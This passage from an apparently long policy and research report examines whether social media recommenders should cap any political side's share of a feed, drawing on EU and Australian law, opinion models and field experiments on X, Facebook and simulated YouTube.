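Social media platforms have weaker reasons to cap their own recommendations than newspapers do. They sell advertising, so lost clicks matter more to them than to a newspaper that earns most of its money from subscriptions. They also commission few of the posts they show, and a partisan who dislikes a cap can move to a rival platform without one.

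A platform that adopted a cap could change the limit or the labels without telling anyone. An owner with political aims could cap one side at 60% and the other at 90%, and individual users would have no way to notice. Outsiders therefore need to know what the cap is, whoever sets it.

### What EU and Australian law require

The Digital Services Act, which the EU passed in 2022, relies mostly on disclosure and choice. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out its main provisions on recommenders:

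- Under Article 27, all online platforms must give users basic information about how their recommenders work.
- Under Article 38, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- Under Articles 34 and 35, the same companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including those that come from the design of their recommenders, and reduce them.

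According to the law firm Freshfields, regulators can ask a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender, and the European Commission can order access to the platform's algorithms and databases. An auditor would need that kind of access to verify a cap on probabilities.

None of these articles sets a share for any political side. Article 34 comes closest, because the risks a platform must assess include harm to civic discourse, elections and media pluralism. A platform could adopt a cap to reduce such a risk, and would then presumably have to tell users about it under Article 27.

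The feed without profiling is not a substitute for a cap. If it shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order, it keeps whatever lean the reader's choices have given it. Duskin and colleagues found that those choices mattered far more than the ranking on Twitter in 2022.

Recent enforcement has concerned health and compulsive use. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll and related features broke the law (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover, which could be around $11 billion for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to contest them. In July, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026), the Commission found that Instagram and Facebook broke the same law through addictive features,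 including personalised recommendations.

The case closest to filter bubbles is in the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (6 November 2026). Officials object that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The same feedback loop can fill Maya's feed with one party's articles. But the Commission's examples are videos about sadness, isolation and body image, and its announcement does not mention politics. The harm to a depressed teenager from an endless run of sad videos is much easier to identify than any harm to an adult from an endless run of lawful articles by one party's supporters.

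Australia's new law makes users choose their default feed. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), which announced the draft in September, proposed that platforms notify every user and ask whether they want a default feed with personalised recommendations or one with only the people they follow. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November, and Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) confirms that the Act kept this choice. Teach Us Consent, the campaign group behind the idea, now wants the same in the UK. Its founder, Chanel Contos, argues that the choice returns autonomy from big technology companies to individuals.

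It is uncertain how many people would give up algorithmic feeds. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans prefer chronological feeds by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic ones by 44% to 38%. Since heavy users receive the most recommendations, a rule that relies on people opting out would change a smaller share of what platforms show than one would expect from the overall figures.

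### Should the law impose a cap?

Fagan (2026), in *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy*, reports that 64% of Americans think social media is harming their democracy. The figure does not show that they blame one-sided feeds or would accept a cap, but this concern helps to explain why governments are acting.

One argument for a legal cap is that a platform that limits itself may lose partisan users to its rivals, whereas a law would bind every platform. Another is that a reader's feed may affect other people. If one-sided news makes someone vote on false beliefs or treat opponents with contempt, the reader's consent is not enough to justify the feed, because others are harmed too. Supporters can add that people do not know how one-sided their feeds are, as Liu and colleagues found, so leaving the decision to readers protects only those who already know.

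The main objection is that a state which decides how much of each political view people see is interfering with free speech, even if it means well. The dispute over the Australian law suggests how opponents would respond. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. The US ambassador, David Brat, warned that vaguely defined harms and heavy fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Both were criticising the law's general duty to prevent harm, not its choice of feeds. A political cap would be far more open to the same charge because it regulates political content directly.

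A cap required by law would face constitutional trouble in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts. The majority reasoned that when a platform selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, the First Amendment protects those editorial choices, and a state may not override them just to get a better balance of views. The Court did not decide whether this protection extends to feeds whose algorithms respond only to what users do online. A bandit algorithm that maximises clicks fits that description fairly well, so a cap on it might survive where a cap on a newspaper's home page would not.

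The US "fairness doctrine" is a precedent for supporters of a cap, but also a warning. From 1949 to 1987, it required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were scarce, a reason that does not easily apply to the internet. When the regulator dropped the doctrine, it argued that stations had avoided controversial subjects so they would not have to air the other side. A cap on the political part of a feed would likewise tempt platforms to show less politics.

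France's broadcasting regulator has set political shares for broadcasters. Rules it adopted in 2017 gave the executive a third of politicians' speaking time on radio and television and divided the rest among the parties, broadly in line with their support. These shares are easier to administer than a cap on articles, because a politician's party is a matter of record, whereas articles have to be labelled and the methods for doing so often disagree.

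That makes the viewpoint neutrality objection harder to answer than it first appears. Although a 75% cap on each side names no party and sets the same limit for both, someone has to decide which articles count as left or right, and a government that controls the labels can favour its allies without changing the cap. A fixed cap also affects the two sides unequally, because it moves recommendations from the larger side to the smaller one. The larger side's supporters would have some reason to see that as the state helping their opponents. Giving the labelling to an independent body would reduce the danger of direct political control, but the larger side would still lose recommendations.

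Supporters also reply that a cap restricts recommendations, not access. Reader r can still search for any Republican-leaning article, follow its author or go straight to the site that published it. This is a fair answer to the claim that a cap is censorship, but it also weakens the case for a cap, because the readers who most want one-sided news can easily get it elsewhere.

A law could avoid much of this by requiring platforms to *offer* a capped feed, just as Article 38 requires them to offer one without profiling. Each platform would choose and publish its limits and labelling method, and users could turn the cap on or off. The state would not have to decide what counts as left-wing, and nobody would get a political mix against their will. Such a law would have little effect on the most committed partisans, who would presumably leave the cap off. Only a mandatory cap would reach them,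 and a government that wants to impose one needs evidence that one-sided feeds harm people other than their readers.

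## Do models predict that a cap keeps opinions from drifting apart?

Models predict that a cap keeps opinions closer together if readers move towards whatever they see, including articles from the other side, but that it can drive opinions further apart if opposing articles push readers away. Most published models of recommenders assume that nobody is pushed away, so we cannot use these models to determine which prediction is right.

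### A reader who moves towards every article

The simplest model, which is only an illustration, has one reader with an opinion x between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Each article has a position p of either −1 or 1, and seeing it moves the reader a small fraction g of the way there:

new opinion = x + g(p − x)

If a share u of the articles is at 1 and the rest are at −1, their average position is u − (1 − u), or 2u − 1. The reader's average opinion settles at that value, wherever it started.

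Suppose the Republican reader r starts at 0.3 and the Democratic reader d at −0.3. With one-sided feeds, they end up at 1 and −1. With a 75% cap, they end up at 0.5 and −0.5. The cap halves the final gap from 2.0 to 1.0, but this is still wider than the initial gap of 0.6. A 65% cap would be needed to keep them where they started.

In this model, people eventually forget what they used to believe. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, added a pull back to the reader's first opinion. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the first opinion (with weight α), the current opinion (β) and the latest article (γ). For a reader whose feed favours the right, it settles on average at

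(α × first opinion + γ × (2u − 1)) / (α + γ)

Their recommender uses a form of ε-greedy that, with probability ε, shows the side with the lower click rate so far. Setting ε to 25% therefore has the same effect as a 75% cap.

In several of their simulations, α and γ were equal. With those weights, r's opinion settles at 0.65 on a one-sided feed and at 0.40 under a 75% cap. The difference is 0.25, half as large as before. If r's first opinion had nine times the weight of a new article, the cap would make a difference of only 0.05. A one-sided feed moves readers with firm opinions less, so a cap also does less for them.

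The model also suggests that a cap could reduce clicks by more than the earlier estimates suggest, since those held readers' tastes fixed. Rossi and colleagues assume that a reader with opinion x clicks on an article at position p with probability (1 + xp)/2. Under this rule, r clicks 82.5 times per 100 articles on the one-sided feed and 60 times under the cap. About 16 of these clicks are lost because the cap shows r articles that suit r less well. The other six are lost because r's opinions have become milder, which makes r less likely to click on articles from r's own side.

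Chance also affects where readers end up. Under the formula, with α and γ equal and ε at 5%, any reader who starts between −0.9 and 0.9 can end up with a feed dominated by either side, depending on a few early clicks. If r's feed settled on the left, r would end up at −0.30, on the other side of the centre. With ε at 25%, this can happen only to readers who start between −0.5 and 0.5, and r would end up at −0.10 if the feed settled on the left.

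### Simulations of whole platforms

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* describes a simulation of 100 users over 30 steps, repeated 200 times. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and nothing in the model pulls them back. Half the users start just above the middle and half just below it. A recommender that shows all users the extreme on their own side drives the upper half to 1 and the lower half to 0. The remedy is to replace a share ε of the recommendations with content whose position is chosen at random. As ε rises, both polarisation and engagement fall.

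Random content has less effect than its share suggests, because some of it comes from the user's own side. At ε = 20%, users settle at about 0.1 and 0.9 on average, which is where a 90% cap would put them. Matching a 75% cap would take an ε of 50%. The paper treats random selection as crude and suggests guaranteeing each group a minimum exposure instead. The recommender could then choose opposing items that suit the user in other ways, as it can under a cap.

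Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users of a video app such as TikTok for 1,000 steps, with 50 runs for each setting. Their recommender uses what each user has liked and watched, as well as what is popular with everyone. They varied the number of positions that videos could take:

- With only the two extremes on offer, opinions split towards both ends, even when most users had started near the centre.
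- With a neutral position added, neutral videos went viral and drew users towards the middle.
- With eleven or more positions, most users found something close to their own view and opinions changed little.

In the second result, neutral videos moderate opinions because the simulated recommender gives popularity as much weight as personal taste, so it ends up showing everyone the same neutral videos. In a related test with eleven positions, opinions became more polarised when popularity had less than half the weight. Centrist articles likewise lost their lead in the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues once left-wing and right-wing readers had their own rankings. If neutral articles did moderate real readers by themselves, a cap might not need to guarantee any opposing ones.

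The size of the effects in this simulation means little, because a single well-matched video can move a user's opinion from 0.5 to about 0.9, which no video does to a real person's politics. Davidson and Ye reran the simulation with users much more attached to their initial opinions and found similar patterns but a much smaller effect.

*Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) models users who are influenced by their friends but also pulled back towards their initial opinions. Even when a platform made only small changes to the network to show users more agreeable content, polarisation rose by 180% in one example network and 260% in another.

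Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026), in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, simulated 600 users and 50 creators, who adapt their content to their audience. When the recommender gave users the content closest to their own opinions, they split into distinct clusters around creators. Another version matched content to the average opinion of everyone within a certain number of links in the user's social network. Using three links greatly reduced the clustering and kept satisfaction high, while using six left users much less satisfied. The researchers also tested the three-link version on a real Facebook network of 4,039 people, but with invented opinions.

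Unlike a cap, this method needs no political labels, but it does not guarantee a variety of views to a user whose friends, and friends' friends, all agree. The study measured how cleanly users divide into clusters but not how extreme their opinions are, so less clustering does not necessarily mean milder opinions. In the same model, users who give more weight to friends give less to recommendations, so any cap can affect their opinions less.

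### When candidates respond to the news

News can also polarise politics through its effect on candidates. *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation* (Hu, Li and Segal, 2021) models an election between two candidates who care only about winning. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing voters care about both policy and which candidate is fitter for office, and they learn about fitness from a news aggregator that profits from their attention. Because paying attention takes effort, the aggregator reduces the news to a recommendation to vote for one candidate or the other.

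When everyone gets the same news, it favours each candidate half the time. Personalised news for a right-wing voter mostly favours the right-wing candidate, but only mildly. Occasionally it favours the left-wing candidate strongly, because only strong news could change this voter's mind. The two effects on beliefs have to balance on average, so if the news favours the voter's own side 90% of the time, the other 10% must shift the voter's beliefs nine times as far.

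In many election models, both candidates move to the centre to win votes. In this model, a small move wins no votes, because voters who have paid attention to the news strictly prefer to follow it. The candidates can therefore stay apart, but only until the gap is so wide that one could gain by moving to a group's favourite policy and winning its votes despite bad news.

Personalisation changes this limit in two ways. With shared news, a candidate must win over centrists to gain anything, but with personalised news and no centrist majority, winning over any one group can be enough, which tends to bring the candidates closer together. However, a right-wing voter who has received very surprising news about the right-wing candidate is very hard to win back with policy, which lets the candidates stay further apart. The second effect is most likely to outweigh the first when following the news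 takes a lot of effort and partisans feel strongly about policy. If centrists are a majority, personalisation always moves the candidates apart, because centrists get more informative news and policy sways them less.

Hu and colleagues therefore urge caution about banning personalisation, but they did not model a cap. A cap would presumably make the surprises more common and weaker. If the news could favour the voter's own side at most 75% of the time, a surprise would be only three times as powerful as the usual news. It is an open question whether the candidates would then move closer together.

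A 2020 draft of the paper is more directly relevant to caps, because it considers aggregators such as AllSides that give each reader a different but balanced selection of news. The candidates end up closer together than with broadcast news, because they can gain by courting several different groups. The lack of shared articles in two capped feeds, which may worry an editor, could therefore be an advantage in this model, at least if the cap is strict enough to give every reader the same political mix.

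### When opposing articles do not persuade

In all these models, opposing content moves people towards it if it moves them at all. Now suppose that r ignores Democratic-leaning articles, or that each one pushes r as far to the right as it would otherwise pull r to the left. The table shows where r's opinion settles if it starts at 0.3. In the last two columns, r's starting opinion has the same weight as a new article.

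| r's reaction to opposing articles | No pull back, one-sided feed | No pull back, 75% cap | Pull back, one-sided feed | Pull back, 75% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards them | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Takes no notice | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Moves away from them | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

If opposing articles repel r, the cap backfires. If nothing pulls r back, it reaches 1 faster under the cap than on a one-sided feed. With a pull back, r ends up more extreme under the cap than without it.

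A cap can fail even if readers click on some opposing articles. Rossi and colleagues assume that headlines influence people even if they don't click on them. If only the articles they clicked on did, a reader at 0.5 with a capped feed would click on 75% of the friendly articles and 25% of the opposing ones, so 90% of the clicks would be on friendly articles. This would pull the reader towards 0.8, where the share of friendly clicks would be higher still. Unless something pulled it back, the reader's opinion would keep drifting towards 1.

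*Preventing Extreme Polarization of Political Attitudes* (Axelrod, Daymude and Forrest, 2021) models 100 people who influence one another directly, without a recommender. When two people meet, one of them moves towards the other's opinion if it is within a certain tolerance, and away from it if it is not. With low tolerance, everyone ended up at one extreme or the other. With high tolerance, everyone converged on a single opinion. At one intermediate tolerance, a moderate majority survived when people rarely met others with distant views, but quickly disappeared when such meetings were more frequent.

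A weak pull towards people's first opinions made a large difference here too. When people moved part of the way back in just 1% of steps, polarisation was about half as great. When they did so in 4% of steps or more, it stayed close to its starting level.

A cap on two sides doesn't determine how extreme the opposing articles are, so distance still matters. At Axelrod and colleagues' default tolerance, r would be drawn towards articles as far left as −0.2 and repelled by anything further left. Mild opposing articles might therefore moderate r, while strident ones might make r more extreme. A recommender that maximises clicks could well choose the strident ones, since, as *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* acknowledges, people sometimes click on things that enrage them.

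Real readers may be drawn to some opposing articles and repelled by others. In the simple model without a pull back, if a quarter of the opposing articles repel r and the rest attract r just as strongly, a 75% cap holds r's opinion at about 0.71. If half of them repel r, the two effects cancel out and r's opinion drifts to 1 however strict the cap is. The models' prediction therefore depends above all on how people react to opposing content. Axelrod and colleagues describe the evidence that people move away from it as mixed, and simulations can't settle how people react because the modeller has to assume the reaction.

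## Does the ranking algorithm itself polarise people?

Experiments that switch ranking algorithms on or off have not detectably changed how people feel about the other party. On X in 2023, however, switching the algorithm on moved some users' opinions on current issues to the right, and switching it off for others did not move their opinions back. Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and a copy of YouTube found little or no effect on attitudes. None of these experiments tested a cap, but they measured how people react when software changes what they see, which researchers have to assume in simulations.

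### Switching the algorithm on and off on X

In 2023 X let users choose between two feeds. One showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In the other, an algorithm hid some of those posts, moved others up and added posts from accounts the user did not follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this choice and ran without X's cooperation.

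The polling company YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks, between July and September. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

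This gave the researchers two experiments in one. Some chronological users switched to the algorithm while others stayed put, and some algorithm users switched it off while others kept it:

| Outcome after seven weeks | Kept chronological feed | Switched to algorithm | Kept algorithm | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans, such as inflation and immigration | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
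| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All four differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two is. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. This result comes from the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, and the true effect could plausibly be as small as 0.04. Switching the algorithm off moved people by only 0.02, also in a conservative direction. That estimate is precise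 enough to rule out a shift of 0.12 back the other way.

Neither switch detectably changed people's party identity or affective polarisation. In its summary of the study, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than deeper political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

But the algorithm may still have increased ideological polarisation by slightly widening the gap between Democrats and everyone else on the issues. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to settle this.

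### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting effect because it changed whom people followed. To see what it promoted, they asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both feeds, and used a language model to label the posts. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones, while the liberal share barely rose, from 32% to 33%. The mix of accounts changed more. Political activists' share of posts rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, while news organisations' share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

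People who had switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists. These accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched back. The researchers worked out what each person's chronological feed would have contained at the end of the experiment. Posts from conservative accounts took up nine percentage points more of that feed for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60%.

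This would explain the lopsided result. Everyone who switched the algorithm off had been using it before the experiment, so many were presumably already following accounts it had shown them. Switching it off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The experiment shows that the algorithm changed both people's opinions and which accounts they followed, but the experiment did not assign those accounts at random, so it cannot show that following them changed the opinions. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also a little older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they wanted to control what they see.

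If the explanation is right, ranking also shapes feeds indirectly by influencing which accounts people follow, and Duskin and colleagues found that followed accounts mattered most on Twitter. Some of the algorithm's earlier influence would then remain in the feed without profiling that EU law requires, and also under a cap that covered only posts from accounts the user does not follow.

The algorithm did not create a filter bubble for Democrats. It raised the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4% in chronological feeds to 9.3% in algorithmic ones. For a Democrat with the average algorithmic feed, capping any one group at 75% of political posts would raise that share to 25%, about four times the algorithm's increase. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how Democrats would react to a cap.

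The tilt towards the right predates Elon Musk's purchase of the platform. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compared algorithmic feeds with the chronological feeds of a randomly chosen control group of nearly two million daily users. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. However, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the algorithm showed users less news but may have made the news they did see politically more moderate. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that amplified both sides might affect opinions differently from one that leaned right.

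### The chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram

The best-known earlier experiment tested only the switch away from the algorithm. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The samples were far larger than on X, at about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce both issue and affective polarisation, according to a Tech Policy Press primer on the project.

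Neither prediction held. People's attitudes did not change significantly, but their behaviour did. Participants who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. The chronological feed therefore cut time on the platform by about a fifth.

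The chronological feed changed what people saw in several ways at once. On both platforms, it contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also contained fewer uncivil posts and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Some of these changes might calm people and others might inflame them, so their effects could have cancelled out in the overall result. A cap would change the political mix, but not necessarily the rest.

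*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* objects that Guess and colleagues did not account for temporary emergency changes Facebook made to its algorithm after the election. For part of the experiment, the comparison group may therefore not have had the usual algorithm. The objection is about how the algorithm affects exposure to misinformation. It also makes the finding on attitudes harder to apply to Facebook's normal algorithm, but it does not show that the normal algorithm polarises people.

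Gauthier and colleagues' study of X gives another reason for caution. Switching off X's algorithm had no detectable political effect either, and if they had tested only that, they would have concluded that the algorithm did not influence opinions. Guess and colleagues did not test anyone who was new to Facebook's algorithm, and Facebook users had had years to follow the pages it showed them. But it does not follow that Facebook's algorithm had shifted opinions earlier, because X was a more political platform and the two experiments took place three years apart.

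### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed how one-sided recommendations were, rather than switching ranking on or off. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos and recruited 8,883 people for four experiments between 2021 and 2024. One was about gun control and three were about the minimum wage.

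In the first three experiments, each person watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, one at a time, from sets of four recommendations. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side. In each set, the "slanted" system recommended three videos from the same side as the one just watched, and the "balanced" system recommended two. Surveys a week before and immediately after the experiment measured people's opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

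The slanted system's three out of four is what a 75% cap would allow, and the balanced system's mix is what a 50% cap would allow. The experiments are therefore more relevant to tightening a cap from 75% to 50% than to imposing one on a feed that is almost entirely one-sided.

The slanted system had almost no detectable effect on opinions, with two exceptions. Conservatives ended up 0.03 further to the right on the scale than with balanced recommendations, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 further to the right. Both results came from the same minimum wage experiment, which had the largest sample. The slanted system had no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

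The experiments could have detected shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. Among moderates given slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video gave slightly more conservative answers than those who started with a liberal one, so the survey could detect persuasion.

However, the slanted system had only a small effect on what people watched. If a viewer picked the one opposing video, the next set of recommendations leaned toward that side instead. Someone choosing at random would have picked videos from the side they started with about 62% of the time, compared with 50% under the balanced system. In practice, the share of videos from viewers' own side rose by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Over four choices, that is between a quarter and a half of one video, and a difference that small is unlikely to have changed many minds.

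The fourth experiment strengthened the treatment by removing choice. Participants watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increase in extremity again had no detectable effect, but the side the videos took had a modest effect on moderates. Nearly 90% of participants said they had learned something new.

Recommendations did sometimes affect how long people stayed. In the gun control experiment, where the average session was 23 minutes, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less under the slanted system than under the balanced one. Liu, Hu and colleagues suspect that many of these "moderates" leaned left and disliked being offered three more conservative videos. In one of the minimum wage experiments, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer under the slanted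 system. The simulations of caps described earlier assume that readers never leave, so they don't account for lost viewing time.

### When the algorithm promotes what people dislike

X's feed algorithm may also give people too much of what they disagree with, although the case for a cap assumes that maximising engagement gives them too much of what they agree with. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users in September and October 2024. Each user completed a questionnaire on 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected posts from both of their feeds. The researchers then scored the posts on the same values.

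Posts from followed accounts tended to reflect the user's values, while the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with them. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the researchers trace this to replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. People often reply to a post because it annoys them, and the algorithm seems to treat the reply as a sign of interest in similar posts. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) claims more broadly that users engage more with content they disagree with, but Epstein told 404 Media that the meaningful mismatch appeared in replies.

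The pattern was stronger for Democrats. Epstein does not know why, but suggests X may carry more right-wing content or Democrats may argue with it more. In an article on the technology site Stuff, the researchers add that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. That would fit the conservative tilt Gauthier and colleagues found a year earlier.

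The study was observational and measured feeds, not changes in attitude. A clash of values also need not be a clash between parties, since a Democrat can object to another Democrat's post. The algorithm has since changed. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users in August 2026 that X no longer favoured replies in this way. He said the company had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts 15 times more weight, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

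A cap would not limit posts of this kind, because they count towards the other side's share. If a quarter of a Democrat's political posts come from conservatives who infuriate them, the feed already meets a 75% cap. If the feed is more one-sided than that, a recommender that favours posts likely to get replies would tend to make up the quarter with whatever the user is most likely to argue with.

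*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter, found that the platform's engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, compared with a chronological feed. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, in which a browser extension made posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes more or less prominent. The experiment lasted ten days and had 1,256 volunteers, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. Affective polarisation rose when participants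 saw more of these posts and fell when they saw fewer. So did their anger while using the feed, but the effect on anger did not detectably last beyond the experiment. Feelings about the other party can therefore change within days when a feed shows more or less hostility, although three months of a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram did not detectably change them.

### What these experiments could miss

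Most of the experiments were short compared with the years people spend on social media. Liu, Hu and colleagues reply that brief exposure is often enough to change opinions. They reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found that participants typically saw the persuasive material for only 101 seconds, yet many of those studies found strong effects. In their own experiments, participants watched for 23 minutes on average. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a single session to radicalise viewers, but it doesn't address repeated exposure, and Liu, Hu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects over months or years.

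The algorithm's effect on X users may level off within weeks. As the table above shows, people who had kept the algorithm gave much the same answers as those who had just switched to it. If it kept moving people to the right by 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, they would move by about 0.9 standard deviations in a year, and those who had kept it would be far to the right of those who had just switched. This comparison is only a hint, because the two groups also differed in other ways.

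Participants' age and experience are another limitation. Participants in the X experiment were about 50 on average, and most people that age have long-standing political loyalties. A teenager using a feed for the first time might be easier to influence, but none of these experiments tested that. Still, settled views cannot fully explain the null results, because some of the same adults on X changed their opinions on Trump and Ukraine within weeks.

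A harder objection is that ranking may change what people post as well as what they see. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages, and posters learn which ones will spread. Over time, this changes the posts available to everyone, including people with chronological feeds.

An experiment on individual users cannot measure how ranking changes what people post. Suppose 10% of posts on a platform were hostile before it introduced ranking, and the share doubled once people learned that hostile posts spread further. A later trial finds that 20% of posts in chronological feeds are hostile and 25% in algorithmic ones. The trial would put the effect of ranking at five percentage points, but ranking has added 15 points to the algorithmic feeds and 10 to the chronological ones.

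Clementson argues for such an effect in a commentary but does not measure it. In the X experiment, the average post in the algorithmic feeds had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological ones, so anyone who wants a large audience has good reason to write what the algorithm favours. Liu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments, like nearly all research on YouTube, treat the supply of videos as largely fixed. Testing a cap with a few thousand users would have the same limitation, because publishers would have no reason to change what they produce for so few readers.

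*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead uses a simulation to estimate what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, though it rose in about a third of the simulated months. Users' attention also spread more evenly across the accounts they already followed. These results concern engagement, so they do not show whether people would post different things or hold different opinions.

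Australia's policy move towards chronological feeds could provide better evidence. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, suggests that it may be a test for other countries. If enough Australians choose a feed with only the accounts they follow, researchers could check whether Australian politicians and news outlets start to post differently. But people who choose that feed will differ from those who don't, and much of what Australians see comes from other countries, where the algorithm will still determine who gets an audience.

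## Do attitudes change when a feed shows less from the reader's own side?

In the experiments so far, none of which tested a cap, attitudes have changed very little. In 2020 Facebook cut like-minded content by about a third for thousands of users, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. Adding content from the other side has had mixed results. It made Republicans on Twitter more conservative in 2017, but slightly reduced hostility towards the other party on Facebook in 2018. Taken together, five new rankings that researchers tried on three platforms in 2024 also slightly reduced hostility.

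### Cutting like-minded content on Facebook

Nyhan and colleagues, who counted what Facebook users saw in 2020, also ran the closest thing to a field test of a cap. They recruited US adults through survey invitations at the top of their feeds and changed the feeds of a random half from 24 September to 23 December, a period that included the presidential election. Facebook moved down every post from like-minded friends, pages and groups in these feeds, whether or not it was about politics. The researchers chose the strongest downranking that did not leave some people's feeds nearly empty. They analysed the 23,377 people who answered at least one survey after the election, while the change was still in force.

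The table shows the average share of the feed from each kind of source, with the approximate number of posts a day in brackets:

| Source | Usual feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% (143) | 36.2% (92) |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% (55) | 27.9% (71) |
| Neither | 25.6% (68) | 35.9% (92) |

The change freed 17.5 percentage points of the feed. Sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting filled 10.3 of those points, and cross-cutting sources filled the other 7.2. Neutral articles can fill the space in a capped feed in the same way. Cross-cutting sources gained about 16 posts a day, but only about one of those was political if politics made up its usual small share of the feed.

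People partly offset the change through how they engaged with posts. They engaged less with like-minded posts in total, because they saw fewer, but were more likely to click on, like, comment on or share each one they saw. They engaged more with cross-cutting posts in total, but less per post. The time people spent on Facebook did not change significantly, which would matter to a platform deciding whether to make the change permanent.

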